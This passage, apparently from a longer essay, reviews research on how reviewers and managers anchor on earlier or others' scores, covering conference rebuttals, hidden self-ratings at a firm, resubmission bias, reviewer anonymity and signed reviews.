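Averages can also hide anchoring in some people. Only 15 of the 54 reviewers with the frozen graph changed their Overall score, all of them upwards, and 28 changed no score. Liu looked at 11 reviewers who kept both their Overall and Evaluation scores but edited their comments on the evidence, and thought that 9 of them might have been anchored. One had asked whether a rise of 0.02 was meaningful, then deleted the question after seeing the larger rise but kept the score. Others found new faults to justify their old scores. These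 cases suggest anchoring, but a four-point scale leaves little room for a modest change of mind, and the reviewer who deleted the question still had a fair complaint that the paper gave no measure of statistical significance.

Reviewers who were unsure of their judgement may anchor more. Those with low confidence gave an average revised score of 5.62, against 6.15 in the control group, while confident reviewers averaged 6.00 in both groups. But each group had only 13 reviewers with low confidence, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

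### What a browser fault leaves out

The correction in the trial was unusually easy to accept. Participants did not have to concede an argument to an author who wanted to win it, and the experimenter had asked them to edit their reviews in light of the new graph, which may have encouraged changes. They also revised their scores minutes after giving them, whereas real reviewers may return to a paper weeks later, when they remember their verdict better than their reasons for it.

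The participants also had little at stake. They received $20, no author's career depended on their scores, and no colleagues had seen their first score. At a real conference, the other reviewers and the area chair, who oversees the paper, can see that score, and Liu and colleagues suggest that reviewers may then defend their position to protect their image. Liu and colleagues deliberately left this out of their experiment because reviewers who can see one another's scores may also move towards those scores, which would make anchoring harder to isolate.

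Reviewers from many branches of computing all read the same paper. Some said they couldn't tell whether even the larger improvement was impressive. Specialists might have judged the frozen graph more harshly, which would have made any anchoring easier to detect.

### Score changes at real conferences

Conference records have real authors and real stakes but no control group. They do show that some scores stay the same simply because the authors never replied to the review. Kargaran and colleagues found that at ICLR 2025, authors had responded to 96% of the reviews whose scores later rose, but to only 66% of those whose scores stayed the same. Reviewers had joined the discussion in 87% of the cases where the score rose and 39% of those where it stayed the same. Some of the silent reviewers may have read the reply and found it unconvincing, but others probably never read it.

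Most score changes were increases at ICLR but not at ACL. At ICLR 2025, 23% of scores rose and 1% fell. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) leaves out withdrawn papers and reports that 30% rose and 1.5% fell. At ACL 2018, 245 scores rose and 248 fell. Since authors argue only for higher scores, this nearly even split suggests that rebuttals were not the main reason for the changes at ACL.

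*Rebutting Rebuttals*, in Communications of the ACM, supports this. At ACL, reviewers changed 13% of scores overall, and 8% on papers whose authors wrote no rebuttal. The article counts only 24 rebuttals as effective, or 1.6% of submissions. But its definition is strict, because at least one reviewer had to raise a score further away from the original average. A harsh reviewer whom the reply persuaded to move up towards the others would not count.

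Gao and colleagues tried to predict which ACL reviewers would change their scores. The best predictor was the gap between a reviewer's first score and the other reviewers' scores. Adding information about the authors' reply, such as how specific or polite it was, improved the predictions only slightly, from 0.526 to 0.540 on a scale where 1 is perfect. For borderline papers the improvement was a little larger, from 0.495 to 0.522. In replies that preceded a higher score, authors tended to point to particular lines and tables, while in those that preceded a lower score they more often just thanked the reviewer and promised changes.

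Reviewers apparently aren't very attached to a first score that is lower than their written review suggests, and some revisions may correct a score that never matched the reviewer's opinion. Louis, Vanleke and colleagues (2026), in *Rebuttals Move Peer-Review Scores, but Initial-Review Structure Bounds the Movement*, studied 73,000 reviews from ICLR 2024 and 2025. They had a language model read each review without its score and guess the score. When the text sounded more favourable than the actual score, the reviewer later raised the score 31.9% of the time. When it sounded less favourable, the reviewer raised the score 8.3% of the time.

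Prompting reviewers to reconsider their reviews doesn't seem to make them more likely to change their scores. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) reports a randomised study in which some ICLR 2025 reviewers received AI-written feedback on their reviews. They changed their scores during the rebuttal period no more than the control group did. Among those who received feedback, reviewers who updated their reviews raised their scores more than those who didn't, but they chose to update and may have been more engaged.

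There are no comparable figures for ICLR 2026. Someone released the names of many reviewers during the discussion period, and after reports of threats and harassment, ICLR reset all scores to what they were before the rebuttals.

Getting reviewers to change their scores more often would not necessarily make the scores better. Arbuzov and colleagues ran a simulation based on ICLR 2025, in which they defined a paper's quality as what its independent reviewers would agree on. Simulated reviewers changed their scores as often, and in the same direction, as real reviewers in similar positions, but learned nothing new about the papers. These changes raised the correlation between two reviewers' scores from 0.15 to 0.26, but lowered the share of selected papers that were in the top 32% by quality from 61.3% to 57.7%.

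Real rebuttals contain information, so their effect could be better than this. The best evidence comes from NeurIPS 2021, where two independent committees reviewed the same 882 papers. If replies and discussion had often corrected mistakes, the committees' scores should have moved noticeably closer. The correlation between their average scores rose only slightly, from 0.575 before discussion to 0.586 after it.

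## How other people's scores pull a rating

Raters can often see what other people think of the same work. A manager reads how employees rate their own year, members of a grant panel see one another's marks, and a reviewer may learn that another conference has already rejected the paper. These judgements may contain information, unlike the number on Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune, so moving towards them can be sensible, but moving further than the information justifies is anchoring.

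Statistics offers a rule for how far to move. If a reviewer and a colleague make independent errors, the reviewer should give the colleague's score a weight of

V(own) / (V(own) + V(colleague))

where V is the variance of each person's errors. Two equally accurate reviewers should therefore meet in the middle. A reviewer who gave a 7 and learns that three equally accurate colleagues gave 5 should move to 5.5, because the colleagues deserve three-quarters of the weight. They deserve less if they share the same mistake, or if they were judging something else, such as the statistics instead of the theory.

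### A year without self-ratings

Bohnet, Hauser and Kristal (2025), in *Can gender and race dynamics in performance appraisals be disrupted?*, studied four years of appraisals at a multinational financial firm. Each October, employees rated their own performance from 1 to 5. Managers normally saw these self-ratings before giving the November ratings that affected bonuses and promotions. In 2016, because of an unplanned change, managers had to rate their staff without seeing the self-ratings. Harvard Kennedy School, where Bohnet works, attributes the change to a software glitch, while drafts of the paper mention a time crunch.

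The accident helps separate two reasons the ratings might agree. Managers and employees have both seen the same year's work, so their ratings would correlate even if no manager ever read a self-rating. In 2016 managers still knew the work but couldn't see the self-ratings, so a weaker correlation that year suggests self-ratings normally influence managers. Employees didn't know about the change, and their average self-rating was the same as in other years.

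According to a late draft, the correlation between the two ratings was 0.46 in normal years and 0.41 in 2016. Squaring these gives the share of the variation in managers' ratings that is associated with self-ratings, which fell from 21% to 17%. The self-ratings had some influence, but most of the agreement remained without them. Managers also gave lower ratings on average in 2016, as expected if employees' more generous scores normally pull them up. This is weaker evidence, because anything else that made managers stricter that year would have had the same effect.

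Bohnet and colleagues expected hiding the self-ratings to help women, who rated themselves lower than men did. Women of colour rated themselves lowest. But when an accident hid the self-ratings, the gender and race gaps in managers' ratings stayed the same. In normal years, managers already marked women down from their self-ratings by less than they did men, so hiding the self-ratings could do little to help women. Managers marked employees of colour down by more than they did white employees, and gave them lower ratings whether or not they had seen the self-ratings. In the United States, closing the gap between Black and white employees would have required raising the ratings of 22% to 28% of Black employees by one point. The firm had no objective measure of performance, so we can't tell from the data how much of this gap was due to bias.

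### How an old rating replaced the self-rating

The published paper's abstract attributes the unchanged gaps to managers anchoring on previous years' ratings. In the late draft, the correlation between a manager's rating and the same manager's rating a year earlier was 0.38 in normal years and 0.43 in 2016. (Bohnet told the Harvard Gazette, in *Why self-appraisals may not be best way to judge job performance*, that managers must have gone back to the previous year's self-evaluations. The figures in the draft concern managers' own earlier ratings.)

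Hiding one anchor may do little, as an example with invented weights shows. Suppose a manager's rating depends 60% on this year's work, 20% on the employee's self-rating and 20% on last year's rating. An employee whose work deserves a 4 rates herself 3 and got a 3 last year, so her rating comes out at 3.6. If the manager can't see the self-rating and relies proportionately more on the other two, the weights become 75% and 25%, and she gets 3.75, so most of the shortfall remains. Last year's 3 may also have been low partly because she underrated herself then, so self-ratings may still affect her score indirectly.

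The rise from 0.38 to 0.43 doesn't prove that managers looked up old ratings, and Bohnet and colleagues had no data on whether they did. If a manager's opinion of someone is stable and self-ratings add year-to-year variation, removing the self-ratings would make consecutive ratings more alike even if no manager looked up an old one.

Relying on an old rating is sometimes reasonable. Last year's performance is good evidence of someone's ability, which matters for a promotion, but the old rating should count for little in deciding a bonus for this year's work. Self-ratings can also be useful because employees know things about their work that their managers don't. But these ratings also reflect how willing employees are to praise themselves, and a manager would need to allow for that.

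New employees are a better test, because they have no previous rating at the firm. In 2016, women of colour in their first year received ratings similar to those of white colleagues, while new men of colour received the lowest ratings. However, there were few newcomers, and the test of whether 2016 was different for women of colour gave p = 0.14.

Bohnet and colleagues changed their conclusions between versions. In the earliest draft, *Supply- and Demand-Side Effects in Performance Appraisals* (2020), they attributed the unchanged gaps mostly to managers' own treatment of women and employees of colour, and mentioned old ratings as another possible cause. In a working paper they wrote that hiding self-ratings closed the gap for women of colour in their first year. In the published version they call the evidence for this only suggestive, which fits the data better.

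### Scientists who saw invented scores

The firm's managers saw real self-ratings, which may have been informative. In *Social Influence among Experts*, first circulated in 2019, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues invented the other reviewers' scores and assigned them at random. In the experiment, 277 faculty members at seven US medical schools reviewed 47 short proposals for computational work on health problems. The proposals competed for real prizes of $500 and $1,000, but only the reviewers' first scores counted.

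Each reviewer gave an overall score from 1 to 8 and then saw a range, such as 2–5, that supposedly came from other anonymous reviewers. The whole range lay above or below the reviewer's own score. Reviewers could then change their scores, as could a control group that saw only their own scores again.

Reviewers who saw the invented scores changed their own in 47% of reviews, while the control group changed theirs in none of its 30 reviews. Of those who changed, 87% moved by a single point, and all but one moved towards the invented scores.

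These reviewers don't seem to have followed the others too readily. By the rule above, someone who gave a 6 and saw a range of 2–5 from just two equally accurate reviewers should have dropped to about 4.3. Most reviewers moved by one point or not at all. *Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* (2019), a Marginal Revolution blog post on the working paper, answers its title's question with "Not so much". Still, a one-point change can matter a great deal when few proposals win. Teplitskiy and colleagues calculated that only two of six winners would still have won under the revised scores. Real reviewers disagree with one another, so this calculation probably overstates the turnover on an ordinary panel.

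Reviewers were about as likely to change their score when the other scores supposedly came from their own discipline (48%) as when they supposedly came from a different one (46%). This might be a sign of anchoring, since people who anchor can follow a number without considering its source. But the proposals needed both medical and computing expertise, so it was also reasonable to take both kinds of reviewer equally seriously.

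Female reviewers changed their scores about 13 percentage points more often than male reviewers, after adjustment for seniority, confidence and expertise. The difference was largest in subfields with few women and disappeared where about 60% of reviewers were women. The most highly cited tenth of reviewers changed their scores about 24 percentage points less often than the others.

Greater accuracy doesn't seem to explain why some reviewers kept their scores. Teplitskiy and colleagues measured how far each reviewer's first score was from the average of the other real reviewers' scores. Men's and women's scores were similarly close to that average, and highly cited reviewers' scores were hardly closer than anyone else's. If men and women were about equally accurate, the women came closer than the men to following the rule. But when some panel members change their scores and others don't, the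 panel gives more weight to those who don't, and so to the proposals they like.

Reviewers changed very low scores less often than high ones. Those who had given a 7 or 8 lowered it 64% of the time, while those who had given a 1 or 2 raised it only 24% of the time. Reviewers who had given a 3 to 6 were randomly shown either higher or lower scores from others, and they responded to both at about the same rate (50% and 48%). So lower scores had more influence than higher ones only at the ends of the scale, where the other scores could lie on only one side of the reviewer's own.

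Reviewers may have good reason to lower high scores more readily than they raise low ones. A reviewer who gives a 1 may have found a fatal flaw, which a colleague's higher score doesn't remove, while a low score suggests to a reviewer who gave an 8 that there is a serious flaw they didn't find. But Teplitskiy and colleagues point out that this pattern favours cautious proposals. A risky proposal tends to attract both very high and very low scores, and the high scores are more likely to change if reviewers then discuss the proposal.

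### A rejection on the first page

Reviewers sometimes see an earlier verdict before they have formed an opinion. Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of this in *Prior and Prejudice* with 133 novice reviewers, mostly master's students, junior PhD students and recent graduates of leading US universities. Each reviewed one of 19 unpublished machine-learning papers, hoping to earn a place as a reviewer for ICML, a large machine-learning conference. For about half of them, a checklist on the first page stated that the NeurIPS conference had rejected the paper the year before. The others reviewed the same papers without that statement. None of the reviewers knew that the checklist was part of an experiment.

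Reviewers who saw that a paper had previously been rejected gave it overall scores 0.78 points lower on a 10-point scale than reviewers who did not (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.30). Stelmakh and colleagues call this resubmission bias. They report an effect size of 0.17, which is the gap divided by 4.5 points, the largest standard deviation the scale allows. With a more typical standard deviation of 2 points, the effect size would be about 0.4.

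A rejection is some evidence that a paper is weak. Suppose that 30% of submissions are strong, and that a conference accepts half of the strong ones and a tenth of the weak ones. A rejected paper then has a 19% chance of being strong, so a reviewer who had to guess without reading it would be right to take the rejection into account. But these reviewers had read the paper, so the rejection should have mattered less. They also scored the paper's clarity 0.44 points lower on a five-point scale. A rejection can't make the text any less clear, so at least part of the effect looks like bias.

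Stelmakh and colleagues couldn't tell which bias caused the effect. The rejection may have acted as an anchor. It may also have led reviewers to believe the paper was weak, and then to confirm that belief by reading the paper less generously. Or these beginners may have deferred to a committee that they assumed knew better.

The effect may be smaller among experienced reviewers, and the highly cited scientists in Teplitskiy and colleagues' experiment followed others less. But about 35% of ICML's reviewers in 2020 were fairly junior volunteers, and every submission went to at least one of them.

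A reviewer who goes along with an earlier rejection also makes that rejection count twice. Reviewers disagree so much that a strong paper can easily be rejected once by bad luck. It has a fair second chance if the next reviewers judge it afresh, but if they mark it down for the earlier rejection, the bad luck carries over and the second committee mistakenly believes its opinion is independent.

### Does the first speaker sway the discussion?

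In *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (2020), Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues tested whether reviewers at the same conference follow whoever speaks first. They chose 1,544 ICML papers that looked borderline and had received differing scores. They asked the most positive reviewer to open the discussion for 755 papers and the most negative reviewer for the other 789. They then asked the reviewer at the other extreme to contribute, so that the same people would take part either way.

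Reviewers followed the request often enough to create a difference between the groups. On a six-point scale, the reviewers who opened the discussion had given an average score of 4.03 in the first group and 2.76 in the second. If reviewers follow the first speaker, the conference should have accepted more papers from the first group, but it accepted 21% of that group and 25% of the second. The difference was not statistically significant, and the confidence interval includes an advantage of at most about one percentage point from a positive opening.

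This is good evidence that the order of speaking mattered little, but weaker evidence about the influence of scores. By the time the discussion opened, the reviewers had written their own reviews and could read everyone else's, so the first message told them little new. Choosing who spoke first also removed a possible cause of herding, since the first speaker in an ordinary meeting is often the most confident person there. And many of the papers may have been too far from the borderline for anyone to sway, since area chairs later classed only 30% of them as borderline.

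Scores moved closer together in both groups. Reviewers who started high lowered their scores slightly, those who started low raised theirs, and each paper's average barely changed. Kargaran and colleagues found a similar convergence at ICLR, but they had no control group, and area chairs sometimes ask reviewers to reach a consensus.

Under the weighting rule, equally accurate reviewers should move towards the average. Doing so doesn't improve the average, and it can make a panel look more certain than it is. Stelmakh and colleagues cite a study from 2000 in which pairs of doctors judged the quality of medical care. Discussion increased agreement within pairs but not between them.

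### Hiding scores

The financial firm has since stopped sharing self-ratings with managers before they rate. Harvard Kennedy School's summary suggests a milder change, showing managers the self-ratings after they submit their first ratings. It also suggests clear criteria, so that managers don't rely on old scores instead. Stelmakh and colleagues likewise suggest that conferences might hide a paper's history until reviewers have formed an opinion.

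If raters record their own score before seeing another's, the other score can't influence their first judgement, but they can still use the information in it. However, they may then stick to the score they have already recorded. Teplitskiy and colleagues' reviewers scored first, and more than half of them didn't change their scores after seeing others'.

Hiding scores has drawbacks. Self-ratings give employees a say in their appraisal, and a paper's history helps reviewers spot authors who repeatedly resubmit weak work without improving it. It is also unclear whether hiding scores improves judgement. The weaker correlation at the firm suggests that managers relied less on self-ratings, not that their ratings became more accurate. Boudreau makes the same point about field experiments on peer review, where the evidence that changing the system alters scores is clearer than the evidence that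 it improves judgement.

Some scores are also hard to hide. ICLR publishes rejected papers along with their reviews, so a reviewer at another conference can look up the earlier verdict. In *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025), Rao, Payan and colleagues report a survey of 2,385 people involved in machine-learning conferences. When asked to rank five possible effects of this openness, 41% put resubmission bias first, meaning that a paper's earlier rejection could count against it. About 30% said that they sometimes avoid submitting to fully open conferences, and 235 of the 411 who explained why mentioned this bias. These answers suggest that worry about the bias affects where some people submit, but they don't measure how large the bias is.

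## Reviewers who worry about how they will be seen

Three groups may judge reviewers by their verdicts. According to *The limitations to our understanding of peer review*, authors who find out who criticised them could take revenge, for example by rejecting the reviewer's next grant proposal or sabotaging a collaboration. Fear of this should raise scores. Fellow reviewers may think a lenient colleague soft or an outspoken one ignorant, so worry about their opinion could raise or lower scores. Editors and conference organisers decide whom to invite again, and a reviewer who guesses that they want strict reviewers may try to be strict.

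Some reviewers admit to the first worry. In The Molecular Ecologist's *Why we don't sign our peer reviews* (2014), one reviewer expects to be "slightly less critical" under their own name. In the 2017 *Survey on open peer review*, 67% of respondents thought people would be less likely to review for a journal that revealed their names to authors. These are predictions, and people can be wrong about how they or others would behave.

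### Harsh critics look clever

*The cruelty incentive* (2023), a Progress Focused blog post, summarises two experiments in which the psychologist Teresa Amabile tested whether criticism makes the critic look good, published in her 1983 article "Brilliant but cruel". Amabile altered New York Times book reviews to make them either positive or negative. Participants rated the negative reviewers as more intelligent and more competent.

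An earlier study described in the same post found that people gave more negative ratings when they believed their audience had higher status than they did. So harshness can bring a reward, and people seem to become harsher when that reward matters more to them. A junior researcher on a panel of professors might criticise a proposal more harshly than in private.

Neither study involved peer review, though. A reader of a newspaper review usually hasn't read the book, and may take a confident attack as a sign of expertise. Fellow reviewers have read the same manuscript and can see when a criticism is wrong. A reviewer also benefits from seeming expert only if someone can connect the review with their name.

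### Hiding reviewers from one another

Rastogi, Song and colleagues, in *A randomized controlled trial on anonymizing reviewers to each other*, tested what happens when reviewers can see who their fellow reviewers are. They ran the trial at the 2022 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), which received 701 papers. They randomly divided the papers and the reviewers into two halves, and reviewers handled only papers from their own half. After submitting their reviews, the three or four reviewers of each paper discussed it on a typed forum, where only those in one half could see one another's names.

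In both halves, the meta-reviewers, who made the final decisions, saw the reviewers' names, and authors did not. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of being visible to fellow reviewers. After withdrawals, 322 papers remained in the half with hidden names and 310 in the other. Each half had 289 reviewers.

| | Names hidden | Names shown |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per reviewer on each paper | 0.53 | 0.46 |
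| Posts by junior reviewers | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Posts by senior reviewers | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Reviewer posted at least once | 36% | 34% |
| Decision closest to a senior reviewer's first score | 40% | 50% |
| Decision closest to a junior reviewer's first score | 29% | 25% |
| Politeness of posts (1–5) | 3.73 | 3.71 |
| Papers accepted | 36% | 37% |

Reviewers wrote slightly more when nobody could see their names, with one extra post for every 15 reviews (p = 0.051). In both halves, nearly two-thirds of reviewers posted nothing about a given paper. Junior reviewers, who were students and postdoctoral researchers, posted equally often in both halves, although a common argument for hiding names is that junior researchers are afraid to speak in front of professors. Senior reviewers posted less under their own names. They may have been more careful about what they said in front of people who knew them,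 or may have felt less need to argue.

The clearest difference was in the influence of senior reviewers. Rastogi and colleagues looked at papers with at least one senior and one junior reviewer, 242 in each half. They counted the decision as closest to the reviewer with the highest first score if the conference accepted the paper, and to the one with the lowest if it rejected the paper. When reviewers could see one another's names, the decision was closest to a senior reviewer for 50% of papers and to a junior one for 25%, compared with 40% and 29% when names were hidden. Senior and junior reviewers tied on the rest. The meta-reviewers knew who was senior in both halves, so the extra influence probably came from how the reviewers treated one another. Juniors may have been reluctant to contradict a professor in front of other people.

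This result is weaker than it looks. The p-value was 0.04, and Rastogi and colleagues tested several other outcomes, which makes it more likely that one would fall below 0.05 by chance. By chance, the half with visible names also had slightly more senior reviewers, who wrote 63% of its reviews, against 60% in the other half, and this would account for a small part of the gap. Rastogi and colleagues call the seniors' influence undue, but they had no independent measure of which decisions were right. Deferring to a professor is sensible if the professor knows more about the topic, but not if the reviewer only wants to stay on good terms.

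Some organisers worry that anonymous reviewers will be rude. Rastogi and colleagues had a language model score the politeness of every post and found almost no difference between the anonymous half and the other half. Two of the model's scores for the same post correlated at only 0.42, but they averaged 60 scores per post, which removes most of that noise, though not any systematic mistakes in how the model judges politeness. Reviewers in the anonymous half also had a reason to be polite, because the meta-reviewers could still see who they were.

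Reviewers' own accounts give little support to the idea that visible names intimidate them. Those who could see one another's names reported feeling slightly more comfortable expressing their opinions (4.10 on a five-point scale, against 3.85), though the difference was not significant. Only 132 reviewers, about 23%, answered these questions, so those who felt most uncomfortable may be missing. Reviewers and meta-reviewers ranked reviewers' feeling safe to speak as the most important consideration in deciding whether to hide names, but on average they preferred hidden names only weakly.

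*Investigating anonymity in formative and summative peer assessment*, by Fraile, Monguillot and colleagues, compared two classes in which students assessed each other's work, one anonymously and one not. About 74% of the 177 students preferred anonymity, but the two classes reported similar levels of peer pressure and fairness.

Reviewers also worry about cheating. Twelve of 167 people in the UAI survey (7%) had experienced dishonest behaviour connected with visible names, 11 of them at other venues. In some cases a reviewer had apparently passed fellow reviewers' names to the authors, who then pressed for a favourable review. This is a reason to hide names even if visible names have little effect on ordinary discussions. Rastogi, Song and colleagues, in *Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other in Peer Review Discussions*, report that later computer science conferences have leaned towards hiding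 them.

The trial provides little evidence on whether worry about how colleagues will see them affects reviewers' first scores. Reviewers had already written their reviews when the discussion began and they learned whether their names would be visible.

### What happens when reviewers must sign

The pressure from authors is easier to study, because a journal can ask some reviewers to sign their reviews. van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues (1999), in *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews*, did this at the BMJ, a general medical journal. They sent each of 125 manuscripts to two reviewers and randomly chose one to be identified to the authors. Two editors, who didn't know which reviewer that was, rated the quality of both reviews from 1 to 5.

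The signed reviews averaged 3.09 and the anonymous ones 3.06. Where both reviewers gave a clear recommendation, 56% of the identified reviewers and 51% of the anonymous ones favoured publication. Fear of authors predicts a difference in this direction, but the confidence interval runs from 9 points fewer to 19 points more, so the trial can't rule out that signing makes reviewers substantially more lenient. Its sample size was calculated for review quality, which editors can measure more precisely than a shift in yes-or-no verdicts.

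Asking reviewers to sign most clearly affected who agreed to review. Of the people asked to sign, 35% declined, compared with 23% of those who would stay anonymous. When someone declined, the journal asked another reviewer from a reserve list, so the signed reviews came from people willing to sign, who may fear authors least. If the most fearful drop out, the remaining reviewers can look unaffected even if signing would have changed many people's verdicts.

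Other trials suggest that signing does make reviewers somewhat kinder. van Sambeek and Lakens (2021), in *Reviewers' Decision to Sign Reviews is Related to Their Recommendation*, cite a trial at the British Journal of Psychiatry, published in 2000, in which reviewers recommended rejection 30 times when their names would be revealed and 51 times when they would not. They also cite a meta-analysis of four studies that found a small effect in the same direction. In the 2000 trial, 76% of reviewers agreed to sign, and *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports by author-suggested and non-author-suggested reviewers* reports that the quality of signed reviews was 5.5% higher.

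A kinder verdict may be just as accurate, since some anonymous reviewers may be too harsh. To test accuracy, researchers need a manuscript with known faults. van Rooyen and colleagues describe an earlier study in which 221 reviewers commented on the same paper. Reviewers randomly assigned to be identified to the authors found no more errors than the others. In another earlier trial, the BMJ revealed some reviewers' names to a co-reviewer instead of to the authors. Those reviewers wrote slightly better reviews, but the difference was too small to matter to editors.

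In a trial reported in the BMJ in 2010, researchers told reviewers that their signed reviews might appear on the journal's website. According to EASE's *Open peer review* (2011), this had no important effect on the quality of the reviews, but it may have made fewer people willing to review and made reviews take longer.

### Why reviewers who choose to sign are kinder

Many journals let reviewers decide whether to sign, and these journals' records cover far more reviews than any trial. Signed reviews in them are consistently more positive. Van Sambeek and Lakens analysed 4,186 first-round reviews in two Royal Society journals. Of the reviewers who signed, 73% recommended acceptance or minor revisions and 2% recommended rejection, compared with 53% and 10% of those who didn't sign. The journals publish reviews only of papers they eventually accepted, so the data contain few rejections.

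Fox (2021), in *Which peer reviewers voluntarily reveal their identity to authors?*, found the same pattern at the journal Functional Ecology, where only 5.6% of reviewers signed their reviews. Signed reviews rated manuscripts almost half a point higher on a 1-to-4 scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Identifying reviewers weakens peer review, study suggests*.

These figures don't show that signing makes reviewers kinder, because reviewers decide whether to sign after forming an opinion. Suppose reviewers write 50 positive and 50 negative reviews, and sign 40% of the positive ones but only 10% of the negative ones. Then 20 of the 25 signed reviews (80%) are positive, compared with 30 of the 75 unsigned ones (40%), even though no reviewer has changed a verdict.

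Generous people may also tend to sign everything, but this is probably not the whole explanation, because few reviewers in Fox's data signed all their reviews. Reviewers seem to decide case by case, which suggests that they care how authors will see them. But if they can protect their image by leaving off their name, they don't need to change the score. If a journal made signing compulsory, reviewers would have to soften their criticism, decline the invitation or accept the risk to their image. The BMJ trial suggests that some would decline.

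*Disparities in Peer Review Tone and the Role of Reviewer Anonymity* (Sahakyan and AlShebli, 2025), the largest analysis, has the same problem. It covers more than 80,000 reviews, about a fifth of them signed, of papers published in Nature Communications and PLOS ONE. A language model labelled each sentence as appreciative, constructive, questioning or critical, and the analysis adjusted for features of the paper and its author. Signed reviews were more appreciative, constructive and questioning than anonymous ones. They were also slightly less critical, but not significantly.

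Sahakyan and AlShebli found no evidence that disclosing reviewers' identities leads to harsher reviews. The usual worry, though, is that reviewers who sign will hold back criticism for fear of authors. These data can't settle that, because reviewers chose whether to sign and both journals publish reviews only of accepted papers. A reviewer who wanted to reject a paper but was afraid to say so under their own name may have stayed anonymous.

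They also report that some differences in how reviewers wrote to different groups of authors, such as more appreciative language for women and white authors, disappeared in signed reviews. They suggest that signing makes reviewers more even-handed. This finding concerns gender and racial bias, though worry about one's image could restrain reviewers who sign. However, signed reviews were only a fifth of the data, so a difference could stop being statistically significant there without getting any smaller.

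### When having to answer for a judgement helps

People who support signed reviews often say that signing makes reviewers accountable. Psychologists have for decades studied accountability, the expectation of having to justify one's judgement to someone. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews this research and examines when accountability reduces bias, when it makes no difference and when it makes bias worse. Much of the effect depends on whether people know what their audience wants to hear.

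In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people for their views on four political issues, such as capital punishment and university tuition. Some participants believed that their answers were confidential. Others expected to have to justify their views to another participant, whom the researchers described as liberal, as conservative or not at all. Half of the participants wrote down their thoughts before stating a position, and half afterwards.

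Participants who knew their audience's politics shifted their stated views towards the audience's. Those who didn't know, and hadn't yet taken a position, thought in a more complex way and considered more than one side of an issue, apparently to prepare for objections they couldn't predict. Participants who had already stated a position spent their effort defending it.

So accountability should help most when people learn about it before they form an opinion and can't guess which answer will please. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement, and that people also need to respect the audience and feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done. Even then, thinking harder can make judgement worse. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, found that irrelevant information swayed accountable people more, making their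 predictions less extreme than the relevant evidence justified. An accountable reviewer might likewise give weight to a trivial detail because ignoring it would be hard to defend.

This helps to explain the evidence on signing. Reviewers always know that the author wants a favourable verdict, so signing a review makes them accountable to an audience with known views and tempts them to please it. They don't know their fellow reviewers' views while writing, but they learn them once the discussion starts. By then they have also committed themselves to a first score, so they may defend it or give way to a colleague, as in the experiments on following others' scores.

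An editor seems a better audience, as long as the editor gives no hint of the verdict they expect. If reviewers think they know what the people in charge want, the same problem returns. In *Do the Right Thing*, advertising agency staff took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Having to answer for their judgement sometimes led them to emphasise information acceptable to the people they answered to, even when it wasn't the most accurate. Telling raters that they are accountable is not a reliable remedy either. It didn't help in a mock admissions task.

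### Messages about helping others and helping oneself

Some prompts appeal to reviewers' social motives. Liu and Feng, in *Factors Influencing Unfair Behavior in Peer Assessment*, tested two such prompts on 145 undergraduates who had used an online platform to assess one another's programming assignments. On such platforms, authors can also score the reviews they receive, so friends may trade high scores and an author may punish a critical reviewer with a low one. Liu and Feng therefore studied the revenge that reviewers fear rather than their worry about how they look.

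The students imagined that they had done an excellent assignment, then read four reviews of it and scored each one. One group saw no message, another saw a cooperative message that their behaviour benefits others, and a third saw a competitive message that their behaviour benefits themselves more than others. Liu and Feng give only the gist of the messages. Neither message mentions a bias or gives students a method for scoring.

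Liu and Feng measured unfairness as the distance between a student's score and a reference score, ignoring whether the student's score was higher or lower.

| Message | Students | Average distance from reference score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 13.0 |
| Cooperative | 50 | 9.8 |
| Competitive | 47 | 8.2 |

Both messages seem to have brought scores closer to the reference, with effect sizes of about 0.45 for the cooperative message and 0.7 for the competitive one. Liu and Feng conclude that the competitive message works better, but the two differ by only 1.6 points, which could easily be due to chance in groups this small. Review quality mattered more than either message. Students' scores were 6.9 points from the reference for helpful reviews and 13.4 points for unhelpful ones.

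The reference score was the average that 30 other users of the platform had given the same reviews, so the experiment measured agreement with other students. A student who noticed that a review was wrong, when most of the 30 had not, would count as unfair. The distance from the reference score also can't separate bias from noise. If the reference score for each review is 80, a student who gives every review 70 out of spite and one who carelessly gives 70 to some and 90 to others are both 10 points away on average. The messages may have made students more careful rather than less biased. Liu and Feng suggest something similar, and also that students in the competitive group may have expected someone to detect and punish unfair scores.

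The hypothetical setting is a bigger problem. No reviewer had actually criticised these students' work, so they had little reason to be angry, and their scores couldn't hurt or reward anyone. A message that works on calm students might not work on one who has just received a bad mark. Liu and Feng also removed responses with abnormal scores before the analysis, which is common practice, but in this experiment those scores might be the behaviour they wanted to study.

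## Telling judges to be fair versus asking them to consider the opposite

Liu and Feng's messages tried to make students fairer without mentioning any bias. Organisations more often tell raters that a bias exists and ask them to avoid it. In 1994 the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke argued that people need more than this to correct a biased judgement. *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (Wilson, Houston and colleagues, 1996) summarises their argument: people must be aware that bias has occurred, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over their response to do so.

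The hardest part of correcting for a bias is often judging its size. Suppose a reviewer gives 4 out of 10 to the methods of a paper that contradicts her own work, then reads on the form that people mark down results they disagree with. She wants to be fair and knows that the bias would have lowered her score, but she can't tell whether it took off no points, one or three. If she guesses wrong, she either leaves some of the bias in place or creates a new one in the paper's favour. Econlib's *overcoming bias* (2010) quotes Wilson and Brekke's survey of earlier experiments with warnings, whose results seemed contradictory because some warnings removed the bias while others led people to correct too little.

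### Seeing bias in other people

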